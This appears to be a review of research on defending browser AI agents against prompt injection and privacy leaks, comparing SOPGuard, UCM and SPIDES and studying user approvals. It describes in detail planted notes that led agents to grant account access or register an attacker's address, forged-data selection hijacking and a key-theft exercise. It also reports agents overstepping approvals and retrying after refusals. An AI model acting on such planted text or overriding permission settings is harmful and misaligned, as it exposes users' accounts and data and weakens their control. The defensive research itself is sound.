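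SOPGuard reduced violations on SOPBench to zero, including in the setup with frames where unprotected BrowserOS leaked data every time. It made tasks take 2.07% to 5.79% longer and added some cost for extra model calls. On four sets of ordinary tasks, average scores with and without SOPGuard differed by at most 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale.

SOPGuard's weak point is that it relies on the same model that has just read the hostile page to identify where text came from. Wang and colleagues tested this with planted text that also told the model to name the current page as the only source. In 100 test cases, handwritten versions had almost no effect. Versions repeatedly improved by another model raised the violation rate slightly, but took many more attempts. The attack is difficult because the stolen text is often already in the database under its true origin, so SOPGuard doesn't need to ask the model.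 But the zero violation rate clearly applies only to attackers who haven't adapted to the defence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

### Hiding what strangers wrote

Another way to limit an attacker's influence is to keep their text away from the agent. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, a system that replaces reviews, comments and similar content with placeholders before the agent sees the page, so the agent never reads them. INTACT instead shows the model such elements one at a time.

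If the agent needs information from a hidden element, it queries a quarantined model that can read the hidden text but can't operate the browser. This model can return only true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a list the agent supplied, so its answer can't carry an instruction to open the attacker's site.

The answer can still be wrong. Suppose the agent asks which of four laptops the manager approved. A forged email could make the quarantined model pick one of the other three, and the agent would order it without having read a hostile instruction. Nikolić and colleagues call this selection hijacking and regard attacks on data as a known limitation of this kind of defence.

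On ten test websites, agents completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Some tasks on a real copy of GitLab needed a free-text answer, such as what feature an issue requested. For these, Nikolić and colleagues let the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first. UCM doesn't protect private data, because it hides only content the site's operator can't vouch for. The agent can still see the user's saved address and could type it into any form.

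### How SPIDES combines labels with hidden text

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a system that covers both integrity and confidentiality. The system keeps sensitive text in variables, so the program around the model can track labels without querying it.

The user keeps a list of trusted sites, whose operators add labels to their pages. SPIDES assumes that the user has accounts only on these sites. It treats everything from other sites as untrusted and public. On a trusted site, the manager's message might look like this:

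```html
<p data-ifc-integrity="untrusted" data-ifc-readers="mail.company.example">
  Please order the ExampleBook 14.
</p>
```

The first attribute means the mail site can't vouch for the text. The second lets only the user and the mail site read it. Elements without their own labels inherit them from their containing element. If there is nothing to inherit, SPIDES treats the content as trusted and public.

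The agent's context, meaning everything the model has seen so far, also has a label, which starts as trusted and public. SPIDES hides any text that would make this label stricter, so the agent first sees only a placeholder for the message:

```
- paragraph "[var_1]" [ref=e7]
```

The agent has two tools for working with such variables. One sends them to a quarantined model, which may answer in free text, but SPIDES stores the answer as another hidden variable. The other, `inspect_variable`, reveals the text and adds its label to the context. After the agent reveals the manager's message, the context is untrusted, and its only readers are the user and the mail site. The context's label can become stricter during a task but never looser.

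SPIDES checks the agent's actions against two rules:

- **P_T (trusted action):** neither the context nor the text in the action contains anything untrusted.
- **P_F (permitted flow):** the site that would receive the data is among the permitted readers of both the context and the text in the action.

The rules that apply depend on the action and the site:

| Action | On a trusted site | On any other site |
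|---|---|---|
| Read the page or switch tabs | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Type or select an option without submitting | P_T or P_F | P_T or P_F |
| Click, press a key, submit a form or open an address | P_T | P_T or P_F |
| Run a script | Blocked | Blocked |

A click on a trusted site has the strictest condition because it may place an order or delete something in the user's account, and SPIDES can't predict what a click will do. When an action needs to satisfy only one of the two rules, private data may go to a site that isn't among the data's permitted readers if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, on the reasoning that no attacker can have caused the transfer. If an action breaks the rules, SPIDES asks the user to approve it.

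### The laptop order under SPIDES

With the original request, the agent has to get the laptop's name from the manager's message. The agent can type a hidden variable into a page without reading it, but this variable holds the whole message. The quarantined model can pick out the name, but SPIDES doesn't let the agent type that model's answers into a page while they are hidden, so the agent has to reveal the name first. In both cases, P_T fails because the text is untrusted, and P_F fails because the shop isn't one of the text's readers, so the user has to approve the typing.

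Once the agent has revealed the name, the context stays untrusted for the rest of the task, so each later click at the shop also fails P_T. Under the published rules, the user would probably also have to approve the search, the addition to the cart and the order.

The user can avoid this by writing, "Order the ExampleBook 14 from the shop for under $900, and file the receipt." SPIDES treats the user's request as trusted and public, and the agent no longer has to open the mailbox. The result depends on where the name comes from:

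| Source of the laptop's name | Label | Type it into the shop | Click "Place order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted, public | Allowed | Allowed |
| The manager's mail, which the mail site marks as trusted | Trusted, readable by the user and mail site | Allowed by P_T | Allowed |
| The manager's mail, which the mail site marks as untrusted | Untrusted, readable by the user and mail site | Needs approval | Needs approval |
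| A review at the shop | Untrusted, public | Allowed by P_F | Needs approval |

The second row might be realistic for a company that can authenticate mail from its own staff. It removes the approvals, but it also lets the agent send the manager's remarks about the budget to the shop without asking. Similarly, if the shop marks the receipt as trusted, P_T lets the agent type all of it into the expense system, including the user's home address. SPIDES prevents attackers from causing leaks, but an agent that shares too much without being attacked may still satisfy its rules.

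SOPGuard would prompt the user about the receipt in every case, and about the laptop's name only if it came from the mailbox. If a planted review led the agent to order a different laptop, SOPGuard wouldn't prompt the user before the order, because clicking "Place order" doesn't copy text from one site to another.

### What the MicroNet test found

Zverev and colleagues built their own benchmark because neither SOPBench nor WASP includes labels for individual elements or ordinary tasks that have to move data between sites. SOPBench tests only leaks between sites, and WASP limits each ordinary task to one site. Without ordinary tasks that require transfers, a defence that blocked every transfer would seem to have no drawbacks.

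Their benchmark, MicroNet, is a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. It has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which need data to move between sites, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks try to make the agent act in the user's account, and the other half try to steal data. The researchers ran everything five times with each of five models: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, and Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

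The researchers assumed a worst-case attacker, which they call Byzantine. For most attacks, as soon as a planted instruction reached the main model, the test program replaced the model's next actions with a fixed sequence chosen by the attacker. This measures what a defence can still do after the model has failed completely. It is a sensible test of a security guarantee, since attackers keep finding ways around a model's training, but the rates don't measure how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

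| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

Each range covers the five models. The first row and the completion rates for SOPGuard and UCM are calculated from the paper's separate results for different kinds of attack and task. SPIDES completed more tasks than UCM with every model. With the two Opus models, it also completed more tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because it hid login details and phishing messages. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes stopped these models when they read such text.

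UCM's attack success rate depends heavily on the mix of attacks. It blocked all 50 attacks that planted an instruction, but the six that planted false data succeeded 43.3% to 63.3% of the time. With equal numbers of both types, the overall rate would have been roughly 22% to 32%. The comparison also left out UCM's option to return free text after the user approves it, which had allowed agents to complete the GitLab tasks that UCM otherwise blocked. An extended version of UCM that kept free-text answers hidden, as SPIDES does, also blocked every attack.

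The six data attacks were a weaker test than the rest. The researchers couldn't predict how a model would use false data, so they ran the models' real responses instead of replacing them.

SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals for each task it completed, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. SOPGuard needed fewer approvals because it checks for less. When the researchers added approvals to the other systems so that all gave the same guarantees, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM under a limit of eight approvals per task. SPIDES's model calls cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, about twice as much as an unprotected agent's.

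The zero also depends on the simulated user, who approved legitimate requests and refused those an attacker had influenced. It doesn't show whether real users would do as well.

SOPGuard had no violations on its makers' benchmark but failed against most attacks on MicroNet. These results are consistent because Wang and colleagues set out to stop transfers between origins, while many MicroNet attacks stay within one site or misuse the user's account. SPIDES has so far been tested only on a benchmark its own designers wrote, in which every page had correct labels. An independent test on other people's websites would be much more informative.

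### Is the same-origin policy the wrong rule?

Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is neither sufficient nor necessary, and they support each claim with a case from MicroNet.

In the first case, a private message on a social network contains instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Both pages have the same origin, so SOPGuard raised no warning, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped it every time, but its confidentiality rule would have let a misled agent type the address into the profile, because the site was a permitted reader. Only the click on "Save changes" failed P_T. On a site that saves text as the user types, the address might be saved before that click.

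In the second case, the user asks the agent to check whether a discount on a speaker is genuine. The agent has to take the product's name from a deals site to a shopping search engine. The name was public and the user had requested the comparison, but SOPGuard still prompted for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES did so in only four.

The first half of the claim is convincing, because a single site can hold both private messages and public pages. The second half is true only if sites supply good labels. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as trusted and public, so it would give an unlabelled mailbox almost no protection. If the user took the mailbox off the trusted list, SPIDES would hide hostile messages but still treat private ones as public. SOPGuard requires nothing from the site and would still warn the user before private mail reached the shop. Until most sites have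 labels, an origin-based check seems the better default, even though it prompts users unnecessarily.

### Who labels the pages?

Marking what strangers wrote is manageable, since Nikolić and colleagues covered Reddit, Booking.com and GitLab by hand with only 15 to 30 rules per site. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write such rules from the page's structure alone, after removing all the text so that a page couldn't give the model instructions. The model's rules missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab, and a missed review section could be enough for an attack.

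SPIDES also needs a list of readers for private data, which is harder to write. The company's mail provider can't know that this user wants to send a laptop's name to a particular shop. It will probably list only itself, so transfers to other sites will depend on P_T or on the user's approval. Zverev and colleagues compare writing these lists to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do. But accessibility information describes the site's own page and doesn't require decisions about other companies.

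Each reader in a label is also a whole site, so the labels can't distinguish between people who use the same one. P_F allows the manager's message to be forwarded to a stranger because the message stays within the mail site. If a user's work and private mailboxes share an origin, as two Gmail accounts do, SPIDES can't label a message as readable in one but not the other.

### Leaks through what the agent chooses

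Labels track text, but an agent can also reveal a secret by choosing which button to press. Agents often did this in AgentTell, the September 2026 study by Shahriar and colleagues.

Shahriar and colleagues define this kind of leak as a difference in probabilities. Let S be the secret, O the choice that the site observes, and V everything else the site already knows. A leak of this kind is possible if, for two different secrets s and s′,

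Pr(O = o | S = s, V = v) ≠ Pr(O = o | S = s′, V = v).

For example, if agents open the "Clinicians" page more often for nurses than for teachers, the choice of page gives the site evidence about the user's job.

They scored each type of secret by how much more often agents picked the matching option after reading it than without having read it. The averages across six models differed widely:

| Type of secret | Examples | Increase in percentage points |
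|---|---|---|
| Personal attributes, account settings and links to particular items | Occupation, subscription plan, ownership of a document | 72.8–95.6 |
| Affiliations, reading interests and credit | Trade union, mental health reading, type of lender | 53.6–57.5 |
| Accounts with other services | Bank, health provider | 2.6–10.0 |

Agents may recognise more easily that naming the user's bank discloses information than that opening a page for clinicians does. Claude, for instance, declined to import health records because that would reveal another account. But the tasks also differed. In three of the four scenarios about accounts with other services, most of the first tasks could be done without the secret. Across 13 scenarios that allowed a comparison, the average score was 70.7 points when the first task required the secret and 32.0 when it didn't.

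The agents' notes help explain the difference. Agents wrote down the secret before reaching the second site in 93.3% of sessions that required it and in 25.5% of the others. Once it was in the notes, they revealed it in more than 80% of sessions in both groups. In one session, the model Qwen had to find the user's role in a trade union, and it later registered the user for an event through the union. In the paired session, it only had to calculate next year's membership dues, and it noted the amount and registered the user as an individual.

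The only safeguard in the study was the user's privacy instruction. Every session included it, so the results don't show how much it helped. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents prefer a general option when one is available and carry less information from one task to the next, but they didn't test either measure.

Nobody has tested SOPGuard or SPIDES on these tasks. SOPGuard would probably miss the leaks, because it compares the origins of text and a click contains no text. With SPIDES, the outcome should depend on the second site. On an unfamiliar site, the agent would have to reveal untrusted text to read the options, and its next click would then need approval. On a trusted site with trusted buttons, P_T would allow the click even though the agent had just read the private record.

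Giving each site its own agent looks more promising. Agents that hadn't visited the first site chose the general option in 87.2% of sessions, compared with 31.2% for agents that had learned the secret. In the laptop task, a shopping agent given only the laptop's model name wouldn't know which employer's staff discount to choose.

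## What should the user still have to approve?

A shopping agent given only the laptop's model name gets stuck if the shop has sold out. It then needs access to another site, or another look at the manager's email to check whether it allows an alternative. Any limit on an agent therefore needs a way to widen it. In most designs, the user decides whether to widen it through an approval, a point at which the agent must stop until the user allows the next step.

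### Before the task, during it or at the last step

| What the user approves | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A scope, before the task | One order under $900 at the shop | The user can't foresee that the laptop will be sold out |
| A new site or right, during the task | A second shop | A planted instruction may have caused the request |
| A single consequential action | Placing the order | The prompts become frequent if too many actions count as consequential |

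Approving the scope in advance is safer in one respect, because no web page has influenced the request yet. CELLMATE's policy dialog asks for approval at this stage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a similar method, plan-level approval, in which the user decides once on an outline of the task instead of answering a prompt at every step. The coding agents Gemini CLI and Codex also ask for approval during a task when they need to go beyond their current limits.

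According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

Asking for approval only at the end can waste the user's time if the agent went wrong early. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirmation at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results are about efficiency and don't show whether people spot an attack at those points.

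### What Chrome asks about

Chrome's agent, as Parker described it in December 2025, asks the user to confirm three kinds of step:

- opening certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information
- signing in to a site with Google Password Manager
- completing a purchase, sending a message or taking another consequential action, which the agent may instead ask the user to do

Fixed rules trigger some of Chrome's checks, and models trigger others.

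| Check | What decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a listed sensitive site? | Fixed list | The user has to confirm |
| Is an address the model wrote known and public? | Fixed rule | Chrome rejects other addresses |
| Is the agent signing in with a saved password? | Not specified | The user has to confirm |
| Is this a purchase, a message or similar? | Apparently a classifier | The agent "will try to pause" |
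| Does the action serve the user's goal? | User Alignment Critic, a model | The critic can veto the action |
| Is a page trying to manipulate the agent? | Classifier | Chrome blocks actions based on that content |

A hostile page can't influence a fixed list, but the list protects only the sites on it. In the laptop task, it would probably cover the bank but not the shop, so the user would get to confirm the order only if a classifier recognised the payment step. Google's wording, "will try to", suggests that the company doesn't expect this to work every time.

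The User Alignment Critic checks each action the planner proposes. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a page can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, it returns the reason to the planner, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

The critic's isolation also limits which errors it can detect. Suppose a planted review gets the planner to order a different laptop for $870. The order still matches the user's request because it is from the shop and under $900. The critic can't detect the mistake because it can't read the email that identifies the laptop the manager approved. The user can catch this error more easily, provided the confirmation names the laptop. Parker gives no error rates for the critic or the confirmations.

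### When the agent clicks "Approve"

A confirmation protects the user only if the agent can't give it. Many services put their consent step on an ordinary web page, where the account's owner clicks a button to give another program access. In June 2026, Hossen tested whether an agent in a signed-in browser would click that button for a request its user had never mentioned.

In one scenario, the user asked the agent only to read a page and summarise it. A two-sentence note on the page presented an access review as an unfinished step in the work and linked to the service's consent page. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any setup tasks listed in a guide. The note in the guide supplied a web address where the service would send the account's billing events from then on. Neither note contained an instruction to ignore the user. Hossen built the agents with Browser Use and ran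 them with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5.

Without a defence, the agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs, granting access in 53 and registering the attacker's address in 20. With a harmless note in the same place, they sent no such request in 92 runs. The consent page displayed a code containing the word "privileged", and one version included a request to review the details before approving, but neither prevented any grants.

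Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access, but the agent still approved the request in 7 of 10 runs. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 attacks succeeded on an earlier version of the pages, whose addresses and markup labelled the parties' roles. A developer who tested only on those earlier pages would have thought the instruction worked well.

A check at the service worked much better. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the task authorises, such as a particular program's access to a particular account. It rejects any request that isn't on the list, which is empty for a task that asks only for a summary. In 70 runs with this check, the agents sent the hostile request every time, and the service always rejected it. The action succeeded in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it.

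The list has to be specific. When the user named one account and the page requested access to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the requested account in all 5 runs, and only the check stopped it. GPT-5.5 noticed the difference in all 8 runs.

Hossen ran the tests on his own server, which required no login or second confirmation. Most combinations were run only 5 to 10 times. A less direct note in small print worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 4 of 10 runs. The program that turned tasks into lists recognised only the two wordings used in the test. The tests show that a service can enforce a correct list, but not that software can derive one from whatever users write.

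An agent that can press the consent button can expand its own access. For example, it might follow a note in the expense system and approve a receipt importer's access to company mail. The importer could then still read the mailbox after the user has closed the agent's container.

The user therefore has to give consent outside any page the agent controls. This could happen in a browser window the agent can't click, on the user's phone, or through a fingerprint check like 1Password's. A check at the service is stronger because it covers every route to the action, but it only works if the service can identify when an agent is acting and receives the list through a channel that web pages can't alter.

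Even then, the agent may persuade the user to approve an attack. In 49 of the 53 access attacks that the service blocked, the agent's final answer listed approving the access review as a next step. A user who followed this advice would give the attacker the access that the service had refused. The approval screen should take its facts from the browser's or service's records, not from the agent's summary.

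Consent also has to come before anything it is meant to control. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws in its coding agent, Claude Code, that let a downloaded project run an attacker's code before the user had said whether they trusted the folder. Claude Code now reads the project's settings only after the user accepts.

### Do people read what they approve?

Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests were presumably legitimate, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic believes that the more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly suggests that repeated approval may come from fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

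Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command that runs a script but not what the script does.

Delegation may also make people less suspicious. According to *Are You Sure?* (2026), someone who has given an agent a job tends to check whether it is done rather than whether it is safe. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator on sites with manipulative designs. A later summary of the study reports that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

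Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one scripted day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 belonged to the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action, and another decided only on actions a model referred to them. The third group first wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action.

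| | Every action | Model review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-task requests approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Out-of-task actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |
| Average time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The participants who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection, mostly because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and these participants later approved two thirds of the out-of-task requests. Even for private data, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A "never" rule would have blocked every out-of-task action in that category without affecting the assigned tasks, but they couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule.

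Not every such approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which a traveller might welcome. Excluding that action, the approval rates would be about 32%, 40% and 61%. The participants also risked none of their own money or data, and the comparison can't show why those with rules approved more.

Yan's assistant overreached with no attacker involved. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them malicious.

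| What the screen showed | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

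More information clearly helped, but the benefit of organising it is less certain. The adjusted difference in malicious approvals between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval included zero, running from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests.

Evaluations of defences often assume a much better reviewer. The simulated user in the SPIDES tests refused every request an attacker had influenced, and SOPGuard treats a click on "Approve" as proof that the user wanted the transfer. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tests a control system for agents that act in the physical world, and instead generates approvals at random. It measures only whether the system blocks unapproved requests and leaves human judgment to a future study.

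If a defence referred every attack to users for approval and they wrongly approved 24% of them, 24% of attacks would succeed instead of none. The rate could be higher in daily use, because half the requests shown to Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, on average, were attacks. If only one request in a thousand is hostile, a user who approves everything is right 999 times and has little reason to start reading the requests.

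It therefore makes sense to ask less often and enforce more limits automatically. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%. Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic gate that tracks where a file's contents came from. In 120 attacked runs per model, it reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. It also stopped four out of 120 legitimate tasks for each model.

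### Which approvals does the laptop order need?

| Step | Worth asking? | What the screen should show |
|---|---|---|
| Start the task | Yes | The company mail and expense system (work), the shop (private), what the agent may do in each, and the $900 limit |
| Search the mailbox and open results | No | |
| Sign in to the shop | Yes, if no session is open | The private persona, the shop's address and the login to use |
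| Type the laptop's name into the shop's search box | No, if the order screen shows where the name came from | |
| Add the laptop to the cart | No, because the user can undo it | |
| Place the order | Yes | The laptop, total price, card, delivery address and source of the model name |
| Use a different shop | Yes | Its address, the persona and any account or saved card the agent would use there |
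| File the receipt | Yes | The work persona, the amount and every detail that would leave the private account |

This comes to four approvals if the user has to sign in and the shop has the laptop. SPIDES would probably interrupt the user several times before the order, although all of those approvals depend on whether this is the right laptop.

Hossain and colleagues recommend that an approval screen restate the user's request, show the exact action, describe its combined effect with earlier steps, and link to the evidence. For the laptop order, it might look like this:

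```
PRIVATE account at https://shop.example

You asked for:     the laptop my manager approved, under $900
This will order:   1 × ExampleBook 14
Total:             $879.00, including delivery
Pay with:          saved card
Deliver to:        saved home address
Model name from:   manager's message, company mail (WORK)   [Open]

                         [Refuse]    [Place this order]
```

The link to the manager's message lets the user check whether the email was forged. The approval should cover only these values, so the browser has to ask again if the quantity or total changes before the agent submits the order.

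The combined effect of the agent's steps matters most when it uploads the receipt. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it. The recipient and file name look right, and the problem is visible only in the earlier step. "Upload receipt.pdf to the expense system" looks just as harmless even if the agent has added the user's whole order history to the file, so the approval screen should list the file's contents.

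A one-sentence summary may not be enough when data has passed through several files. When a violation depended on several steps, the volunteers approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with the consequence screen and the same number with the log.

### Vague requests, refusals and old permissions

Designers disagree about what a vague request, such as one that names only "the shop", should allow. Hossen's check, like CELLMATE, grants nothing until the user is more specific, so it also blocks legitimate pages the user wanted the agent to follow. Hossen didn't measure how often people would have to restate a task.

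Other agents infer what the user meant. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", but it created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft does little harm, but the same inference would be much riskier when placing an order. Users could turn off this inference only by blocking the tool.

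For the laptop task, asking the user one question before the agent starts would be a reasonable compromise. The browser could list the shops where the user already has an account as choices, since that list doesn't come from a page an attacker can edit.

A precise request isn't always safe either. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that sent secret keys to an outside server, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Checking Claude's actions against the user's request would not have caught this, because the theft was part of the request. Only a limit on what the agent can reach or where it can send data would have helped.

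The scope of a refusal is also unclear. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a user denies permission. Looking for another route is useful if the user objected to one method, but not if they objected to the goal. Hossen's agents also kept trying, with 103 rejected requests in 70 runs. A "Refuse" button could let the user choose between "not this way" and "not at all", although this adds a decision to every refusal.

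Longer-lasting permissions mean fewer prompts but may outlive the reason for granting them. Permission to place the laptop order should end once the order is placed, while permission to read public product pages could last for months without much risk. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated decisions and propose a narrow lasting rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient, for the user to confirm. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

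Users also need a way to withdraw permissions. Only six of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke them, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Commercial agents generally did better. However, reopened sessions in Anthropic's Claude Cowork kept their access to folders, and the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser.

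Revoking the agent's permission may leave other access in place. The shop session can stay open, and a program the agent approved on a service's consent page keeps its access until the user cancels it with that service. Anthropic gives each Cowork session its own limited token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's other logins. A browser could list every permission, login and outside grant from a task in one place, but it could cancel an outside grant only if the service offered a way to do so.
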